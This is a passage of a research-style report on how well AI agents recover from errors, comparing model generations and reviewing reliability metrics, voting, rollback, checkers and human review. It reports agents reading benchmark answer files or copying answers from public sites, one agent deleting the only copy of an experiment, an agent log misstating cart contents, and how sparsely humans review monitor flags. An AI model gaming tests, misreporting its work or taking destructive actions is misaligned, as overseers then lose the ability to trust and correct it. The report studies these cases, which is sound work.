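| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 0.74 | 32.8% |

Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks. The web runs used a different model and scaffold, so the difference doesn't establish that errors on websites are harder to fix. The web records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error had been fixed.

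Comparing the two Claude models is fairer. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the recovery rate was 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The median recovery took two steps for every model, so the newer Claude wasn't typically faster. That median excludes errors the agents never repaired, and a few desktop recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

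Each model's recovery rate covers only its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the earlier Claude model, and if the ones it avoided were the easy ones, the rise in its recovery rate understates its progress. Results in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggest how strong this effect might be. The most accurate of the three models tested, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The DeepSeek model may be worse at correction, or its remaining errors may be harder. A rise in recovery rate is therefore stronger evidence of progress when errors also become rarer, as they did between the two Claude models, than when the errors stay the same.

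The comparison between the two Claude agents is still uncertain because Duan and colleagues don't report whether both had the same scaffold and step limit, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to recover. Their quality checks also removed 56 of the older model's 360 runs but 21 of the newer model's 360.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet left about 1.05 errors unrepaired per run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 0.35, mostly because it made fewer errors. If the newer model had repaired only the same share of its errors as the older one, it would have left 0.55, so better repair removed more than a third of what would have remained.

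The benefit to users depends on whether the agent recovers from every error in a task. On ReInBench, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. If a task involves two independent errors, a rise in the recovery rate from 43.8% to 64.4% increases the chance of recovering from both errors from 19% to 41%.

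The improvement was also uneven across tasks. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks on which all three desktop models made errors and at least one model repaired all of its own. On 52.9% of these tasks, only one model repaired all of its errors. A model with a higher recovery rate may therefore fail to recover on some tasks where the model it replaced succeeded.

### Two OpenAI models facing the same errors

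The SecondChance test by Dokme and colleagues restarts every model from the same saved mistakes, so the comparison isn't affected by models making different errors. In a supporting study, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6.1-sol three times on each of 37 errors that the researchers knew how to fix. Both models had the same tools and a low limit on reasoning. Each table cell gives the number of runs in which the model corrected the error, followed by the number of complete recoveries.

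| Help given | GPT-5.5, τ²-Bench | GPT-6.1-sol, τ²-Bench | GPT-5.5, BFCL | GPT-6.1-sol, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 27, 20 | 6, 2 | 14, 9 |
| Notice of an error | 0, 0 | 33, 27 | 8, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Location of the error | 1, 0 | 38, 32 | 7, 3 | 11, 3 |
| Repair plan | 29, 21 | 49, 44 | 39, 13 | 42, 21 |
| Runs in each cell | 54 | 54 | 57 | 57 |

In the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, GPT-5.5 never corrected an error without help, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in half of its runs. GPT-5.5 mostly failed to work out what needed repair. It could make the repair when it had a plan, and did so in 29 runs. The strict definition of complete recovery can't explain the gap between the models, because GPT-5.5 failed at the first requirement.

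The usual test scores would not have shown most of this difference. Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the task's own test in 36 of its 54 runs and GPT-6.1-sol in 50. GPT-5.5 got the customer's service working in many of those runs but left the original mistake in place every time.

The gap was much smaller in BFCL, and when the models were given only the location of the error, each completed three recoveries. The τ²-Bench result may depend on the kind of error. All 18 of its errors came from telecom tasks, and in 17 of them an agent had acted on the wrong item, such as the wrong phone line. GPT-6.1-sol may be especially good at spotting that mistake. Most BFCL errors were unwanted changes elsewhere in the system.

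### Few comparisons within one model family

Bu and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model on the same errors. When each model took over a computer task immediately after an error, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 5.1% of the tasks and the newer, slightly larger Qwen3-VL-8B completed 48.1%. Both models come from Alibaba, where the researchers work. Each model had to repair the error and then finish the task, so a more skilled model would succeed more often even if it were no better at repair.

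Comparing each model's results at different distances from the error removes some of the effect of skill. When the models took control five steps after the error, once its effects had spread, the older model's success fell by three-quarters, to 1.3%, and the newer model's fell by about half, to 25.0%. This suggests that the newer model also copes better with the consequences of errors, although 1.3% is too close to zero for a precise comparison.

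The evidence from agents consists of three comparisons between an older and a newer model in the same family, plus METR's comparison of GPT-4 with o1. The two Claude models worked on the same tasks but made different errors. The two OpenAI models faced the same errors, but only a few kinds, and the models may differ in size as well as generation. The two Qwen models faced many kinds of error, but their scores reflect general skill as well as repair. In all three pairs, the newer model appears to repair errors better, but each comparison covers only two releases, so they can't show whether progress is steady.

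A cleaner test would expose several releases to the same varied errors and count only the tasks each release can complete when no error is present, as Sah and colleagues did with lost confirmations.

### Why better repair need not change κ

Hamilton's estimates of κ showed no clear trend as models improved. Newer models may still repair more of their errors, because repairing a larger share at every stage lowers the hazard rate throughout a task without changing κ. A rise in the recovery rate from 43.8% to 64.4%, the difference between the two Claude models, would cut the hazard rate by 37% in both the first hour and the tenth.

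Under the Weibull curve, multiplying the hazard rate by r multiplies the 50% horizon by r^(−1/κ). A 37% drop in the hazard rate would make the horizon 1.6 times as long if κ is 1, and 2.1 times as long if κ is 0.6. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because many unrepaired errors don't cause a task to fail.

METR's own results are consistent with κ staying the same across models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. If κ is constant, the 80% horizon stays a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same pace. If newer models had moved from a κ of 0.6 to the human value of 0.37, the 80% horizon would have fallen from about 15% to about 5% of the 50% horizon.

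Better repair is unlikely to explain most of the growth in horizons. With κ at 0.6, the ninetyfold increase between the early versions of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 required a hazard rate about 15 times lower. To achieve that through repair alone, models would have had to cut the share of errors they left unrepaired from, say, 60% to 4%. The measured gains in repair are far smaller, so newer models must also have made fewer errors or become able to do work that older ones couldn't.

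Repair would lower κ only if agents got better at it during a task, and there is some evidence that they might. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run and 47.5% of those of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But the 76.0% figure covers only types of error that the agent had already repaired, so it would be high even if the agent had learned nothing.

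Studies of recovery also measure progress through a task by counting the agent's steps, while κ is based on how long the task takes a person. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, so an error at step 60 may come early in the work. ReInBench records the step at which each error began, so researchers could check whether the newer Claude's advantage grows later in a run, but Duan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

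## Whether newer models are more consistent and better at predicting their own failures

A user deciding whether to check an agent's work needs to know more than how often it recovers from errors. Suppose an agent gets nine out of ten flight bookings right. That success rate doesn't show whether the agent always fails on the same kind of booking, warns the user when a booking has probably gone wrong, or might fail on any booking without warning. The agent is much more useful in the first two cases.

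In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues developed measures that can. Their group at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

### Four dimensions of reliability

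Rabanser and colleagues drew on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money;
- robustness: how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or the user words the request differently;
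- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the breach could do.

Twelve measures cover these dimensions. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a high average.

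### Repeated runs, faults and reworded requests

The tests used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, gives the agent a customer-service job, in this case for an airline, where it can change bookings and issue refunds.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the computer hardware.

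The researchers then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. GPT-4o reworded each request five times, adding the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. The testing software changed the format of data, for example from a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. In another set of runs, it introduced a fault such as a timeout into a fifth of all tool calls.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its answer or solution was correct. They also used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity.

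### Scoring consistency and confidence

Let p_t be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, and T the number of tasks. Outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)².

With five runs, a task contributes 1 to the consistency score if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails a task is as consistent on it as one that always succeeds. The first preprint mistakenly scored every split result as zero, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Consistency figures quoted from that version make agents look more erratic than they were.

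Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. The researchers group the runs by stated confidence. If group b contains n_b of the N runs, with average confidence c_b and success rate y_b, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N)·|y_b − c_b|.

An agent that claims 90% confidence in every task but succeeds at only 60% scores 0.7.

Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers pair every success with every failure and count the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

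discrimination = (pairs with higher confidence in the success) / (successes × failures).

Perfect discrimination scores 1, and confidence chosen at random scores about 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated without distinguishing its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and claims 80% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the 20 failures. An agent that claims 40% confidence in its successes and 10% in its failures is badly calibrated, but a user could find every failure by checking the tasks it rated at 10%.

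### What improved and what didn't

The table averages the dashboard's scores for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15 agents. These groups are based on accuracy, not release date, though newer models are generally more accurate.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
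| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Share kept when data formats change | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Share kept when requests are reworded | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Calibration improved the most, but unevenly. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent ones, especially Claude models, was much closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, but on τ-bench Rabanser and colleagues still found severe overconfidence in all the agents and only modest improvement in the newer Claude models.

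Newer models also broke fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare.

Most agents already handled failing tools and changed data formats well, so newer models had little room to improve. Rewording the request hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search. The latest models handled rewording modestly better.

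Consistency barely improved in newer models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Discrimination on GAIA didn't improve noticeably, and got worse in some of the most recent models. The paper describes discrimination on τ-bench as generally improving, but it also reports that for most models, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random selection.

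The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80.0% of its tasks and had a discrimination score of 0.54. If a user could check only a fifth of its work, checking the tasks it was least sure of would find only slightly more failures than checking tasks at random. Its overall predictability score was still the third highest of the 15 agents.

### Why the overall score moves so little

Princeton University reports that reliability improved slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable overall.

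The comparison between reliability and accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the reliability score. A third of that score is robustness, where even the weakest agents score above 0.8, so most agents had little room to improve on that part. Accuracy had more room to rise. Reliability could therefore appear to improve more slowly than accuracy even if both were progressing equally fast.

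The other components have the opposite problem, because they tend to rise with accuracy even if nothing else changes. Suppose an agent has the same independent chance p of success on every run of every task. Its expected consistency over five runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5, which is 0.20 at p = 0.5 and 0.85 at p = 0.95, even though its failures are equally random in both cases.

Predictability scores can also rise with accuracy alone. They are based on the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with perfect calibration and no discrimination scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. The most accurate agent can therefore have a high predictability score even if its confidence barely indicates which tasks it has failed.

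The overall score is therefore weak evidence that reliability as a whole has stalled, and the individual measures are more informative. The consistency scores in the table mean that two runs of the same task ended differently about 18% of the time for the least accurate agents and 12% of the time for the most accurate. The average gap between confidence and success shrank much more, from 0.46 to 0.14.

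Rabanser and colleagues accept that other weightings are possible and recommend looking at the measures that matter for a given use. For example, taking the same steps each time makes an agent easier to audit but doesn't help with brainstorming.

They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that level. For now, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. If an agent does, its developers can find the cause and its users can avoid those tasks, which isn't possible if the failures change from run to run.

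### Twenty-six tasks and one scaffold

τ-bench contributed only 26 tasks. The airline set originally had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers. Leaving these in would have distorted the results, since an agent that was right and confident would have counted as overconfident. Calibration did improve when Rabanser and colleagues removed them.

In the smaller set, however, an agent that completes 80% of the 26 tasks fails only about five, so its discrimination score depends mostly on how it rated those five. A difference of one or two tasks between an older and a newer model could look like a trend.

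GAIA is larger, but it also had problems. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers. Copies were also on public websites, and some agents went straight to them. File paths also revealed the name of the benchmark. The researchers closed these routes and added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel file. The figures above date from after these repairs.

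Each set of tasks ran in a single scaffold. The researchers acknowledge that other scaffolds might give different results, and they plan to add Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.

Xingyu Zhao (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, arguing that reliability has to be assessed for particular users and conditions of use, as in traditional software engineering. On this view, a benchmark counts as evidence only if it resembles the intended use or someone can justify the link between them. An airline could therefore learn much more from τ-bench than a law firm could.

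Rabanser and colleagues accept the traditional definition but argue that nobody can yet apply it to agents in general, because that requires a known mix of tasks and an agreed meaning of failure. They offer their measures as a substitute until those exist. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an organisation that already knows what work its agent will do needs a substitute less.

### Whether these measures capture error handling

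None of the twelve measures counts how many errors an agent notices or repairs in its own work, so a higher consistency score could come from making fewer errors or from repairing more of them.

Tolerance of failing tools appears to come closest, but the test exposed agents to few errors. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before it passes the error to the agent, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail for only about one fault in ten. Since faults affect a fifth of calls, the agent sees an error in about 2% of calls, and an agent that makes 20 calls would see no errors in about two-thirds of its runs.

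The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well agents respond to faults. Sah and colleagues found much lower recovery in their tests of lost confirmations.

Discrimination is more relevant to error awareness, because an agent that reports low confidence after failing has at least recognised that something may be wrong. The weak results on GAIA fit the evidence that agents often overlook their own mistakes, even when asked to reflect. But the agents gave their confidence only after finishing, so they could not act on their doubts. A model could become much better at repairing errors during a task, as the comparisons of recovery rates suggest newer models have, without becoming any better at judging the errors that remain.

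### Failures that cluster on particular tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 100 everyday tasks based on real requests to AI assistants. For each task, the agent has a simulated user's files, emails and calendar, some of them out of date or contradictory. The researchers ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination, for 53,100 runs in total.

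GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. When it tried the same task three times with the same settings, it passed at least once in 75.1% of cases and all three times in 48.8%.

These figures would be very different if failures were random. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be 95% (1 − 0.375³), and the probability of three successes would be 24% (0.625³). The three published rates determine the full distribution of successes over three attempts.

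| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If failures were random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at a task all ended the same way 74% of the time, compared with 30% if failures were random, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. Settings can't explain much of this, because its pass rate stayed between 55% and 65% in every scaffold and between 60% and 64% at every level of effort. METR's repeated runs, described earlier, show the same pattern in older models.

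When an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks, it is easier to manage if those tasks recur. A company that has seen an agent fail three times at reconciling invoices can give that job to someone else and keep using the agent for other work. But clustering also means that retrying often won't help. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts in a quarter of cases, which suggests a lasting gap in ability, or a habit the agent doesn't recognise as an error, more than bad luck.

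Some of these habits are minor. A run passes only if it meets every requirement for the task. One task asked the agent to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files behind its decision. Across all the models, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. A model that tends to leave out its sources will repeatedly fail a task like this, even though many users would be satisfied with its choice of restaurant.

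Grading errors, on the other hand, can make a model look less consistent than it is. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of GPT-6 Astra's mixed results must therefore come from the grader, so Astra is probably more consistent than the table suggests.

Averaged over every combination of model and scaffold, the pass rate was 44.4%. Agents passed at least once in 61.2% of cases and all three times in 28.2%. So when an agent passed a task at least once, it passed all three times in about 46% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-6 Astra. The leading model is more consistent by this measure, but a higher pass rate would raise that figure even if failures were random. Comparing one strong model with an average also doesn't show how consistency changes from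 one release to the next.

ShellBench also provides a rough measure of rule-breaking. GPT-6 Astra failed a safety requirement in 9.4% of its runs, the lowest rate of the 12 models. In one task, an agent could use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but wasn't allowed to reveal the entry in its reply. Among all runs that got everything else right, 9.9% failed on safety. These rates aren't comparable with the Princeton results, because the rules differ and an agent can fail some of the safety requirements just by leaving something out of its answer.

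### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Models can also be inconsistent on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four similar versions, and each model answered every prompt several times.

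The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On average, though, they answered every version correctly in all four runs for only 85.8% of families. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a family would be right only 61% of the time, so here too the errors cluster in certain families. The gap between the share of families a model could solve and the share it solved every time was 80.1 percentage points for the weakest model and 7.6 for the most consistent.

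These are single answers without tools, so the results measure consistency, not recovery. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. This selection biases the results against those five models, so a newer model could look more consistent than GPT-5.5 partly because its errors weren't used to choose the questions.

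Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and reasoning for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots may therefore keep misreading the same detail no matter how long it reasons.

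## Checks, voting and rollback around the model

A company that uses an AI agent usually can't retrain the model, but it can test the agent's work, run the agent several times, save copies of its files or have a person approve its actions. These measures can make the whole system better at handling errors than the model alone.

### How many errors remain

Suppose an agent makes an error in a share p of its steps, notices a share d of its errors and repairs a share r of those it notices. The share of steps that still contain an error is

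p(1 − dr).

If p is 5%, d is 40% and r is 50%, unrepaired errors remain in 4% of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the agent makes 50 errors, notices 20 and repairs 10, leaving 40. Doubling d to 80% would reduce the rate of unrepaired errors to 3%, and so would repairing every error the agent notices. Doing both would reduce it to 1%.

Training on recovery examples raises d by changing the model. An outside check can raise d without changing the model, rollback can raise r, and voting lowers p.

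The formula leaves out correct work that an agent spoils by revising it, as models often did in the tests described earlier. Spoiling 1% of the correct steps would raise the remaining error rate from 4% to 4.95%.

### Independent checking

An independent checker judges an agent's finished work, or the record of its steps, without relying on the agent's own account. If the checker rejects the work, the agent tries again or a person takes over.

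Checking works best when a program can read the result directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a programmed check agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an AI judge agreed with them on 95. The program could read the exact state of each application, but the AI judge had to infer it from partial evidence, such as the visible part of a terminal.

But a program checks only what somebody thought to test. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source software to review 296 AI-written changes. About half of the changes that passed the automatic tests weren't good enough to accept. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The reviewers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and the estimate of about half adjusts for this inconsistency. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback,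 and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do.

Formal proof is stricter, because a proof checker confirms that every step follows. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that the model may still write the statement to be proved. For example, a model asked to prove that a program never charges a customer twice might prove only that it never does so within the same second. The proof would be valid, but the program could still charge the customer twice.

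Many tasks have no test or proof, and AI judges are much weaker on those tasks. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long agent runs. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Some judges flagged too many correct runs, and others missed too many failures.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, on mistakes that people had marked. Scout picked the best of several runs by the same agent, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on bioinformatics tasks. A checker can therefore be useful even if it's much smaller than the agent, but choosing among runs helps only when at least one of them is good.

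A passing result can also hide damage. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to estimate which kinds of check could have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs. An independent judge could have caught 74% of them, human review 33% and tests 21%. In most of these runs the agent was answering questions, which often leaves nothing to test. Nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. AI judges often miss the first mistake, so 74% is better read as an upper limit than as a likely detection rate.

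### Voting

For a vote, the scaffold puts the same question to a model several times, or to several models, and keeps the most common answer. If three independent runs each get a yes-or-no question wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. The chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.7%.

The calculation holds only if the voters' errors are independent. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when errors are correlated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than its average voter. For example, if three voters each err 5% of the time, and exactly two of them share every error, the majority is wrong 7.5% of the time.

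The best-known success of voting is solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and completed every move correctly.

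Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new positions. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model had become confused. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer has a chance p of being wrong, and there is only one wrong alternative, the wrong answer gets a lead of k votes first with probability

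1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Wrong answer leads by three first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.0000001% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.015% |
| 40% | 35% | 23% |
| 60% | 65% | 77% |

In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, about one short answer in a thousand was wrong. At that rate, using one answer per move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Voting on each move until one answer led by two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three would raise the chance to 99.9%.

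The method needs steps this small. Each move has one right answer in a fixed form, so the scaffold can count identical answers. It couldn't do this with reports or programs, because two good ones rarely match word for word. If each call covered several moves, fewer answers would match exactly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Short calls also limit the self-conditioning effect described earlier. The researchers could check any move against the known solution, so they measured the error rate on a sample and chose the necessary lead before starting.

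Most work doesn't divide up so neatly. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not make one. A short computer program could also have solved the puzzle. Even here, the errors weren't fully independent. The first two answers were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance, though discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of such steps. One step took 18 rounds of voting.

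### When the voters share an error

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a row. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although that version takes only 195 moves. The model was nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on those hard moves more likely, as the last row of the table shows.

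Pushkin and Abbé had more success when the model looked ahead. If its first answers disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves, and the scaffold took the vote over these longer predictions. Looking ahead could expose a bad move by its consequences. Success rose to 100%, 56% and 76% on the three sizes. But the scaffold looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it misses any error that the model makes every time.

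Shared errors are common in tasks that require judgement. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models asked to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions and programs. They estimated how strongly the voters' errors were correlated, where 0 means independent and 1 means voters err on the same cases. The median correlation for repeated runs of one model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

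In Li and Hai's simplest model, a majority of infinitely many voters with error rate p and correlation ρ is still wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.6, this comes to 1.7%, more than twice the 0.7% for just three independent voters.

Asking one model repeatedly worked in the Towers of Hanoi because most of its errors were random slips. Asking again does much less to change a mistaken judgement. Voting also helps less when failures cluster on particular tasks. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed at least two of three attempts in 63.6% of cases, barely more than the 62.5% for a single attempt.

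Taking a vote among different models doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Rollback and saved states

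A rollback system saves copies of the agent's files and data as it works. When the agent or a checker finds a problem, the system restores an earlier copy and the agent tries again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's record of the task and its environment, so that the two match. The system also keeps a memory of the failed attempt, because the agent might otherwise repeat it.

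Rollback still depends on someone or something noticing the error. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent calls a rollback tool when it decides to go back and gives a reason, for example that it now doubts an earlier assumption. It therefore won't use the tool to correct an assumption it never doubts.

Rolling back may not help if the agent then follows the same bad plan. According to the AI annotator, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

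*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A payment or a sent message fails the last condition, even if the sender later gets a refund or deletes the message.

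Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their actions are, and put 21.5% in the least reversible class. The share rises to 57% if the 333 tools in the read-only class are excluded. These labels are drafts, and the share depends heavily on how strictly one applies the conditions for each class. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from AI, the new rating matched the draft for 75 tools and classed 67 as less reversible.

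Restoring a file can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy erased edits that a colleague had made after it was saved. Merging the versions preserved those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits.

Rolling back an agent can make it repeat an action that the rollback can't undo. If a system returns an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent may lose its record of the payment and pay again. Wang and colleagues note that current rollback systems allow this. A safer system would keep a separate log of payments and messages that the rollback doesn't erase.

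Another option is to delay the action. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent could overwrite good job records with bad ones. A consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo a mistake. The same approach could hold back a payment or an email for a few minutes, though this would slow the work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and says that reversing effects outside the agent's own system is rarer still.

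### Human review

A person can approve each action in advance, inspect the finished work or review only the cases that an automatic monitor flags. Reviewing flagged cases takes the least time, but people miss whatever the monitor doesn't flag and usually see only a fraction of what it does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand records.

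People who inspect an agent's work often miss errors that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

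Their success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is small, but the pattern is a concern with agents that are nearly always right, because their reviewers would rarely see a failure.

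Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on reviewing a web-browsing agent. In one case, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

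Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of them. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the automatic check performed equally well throughout.

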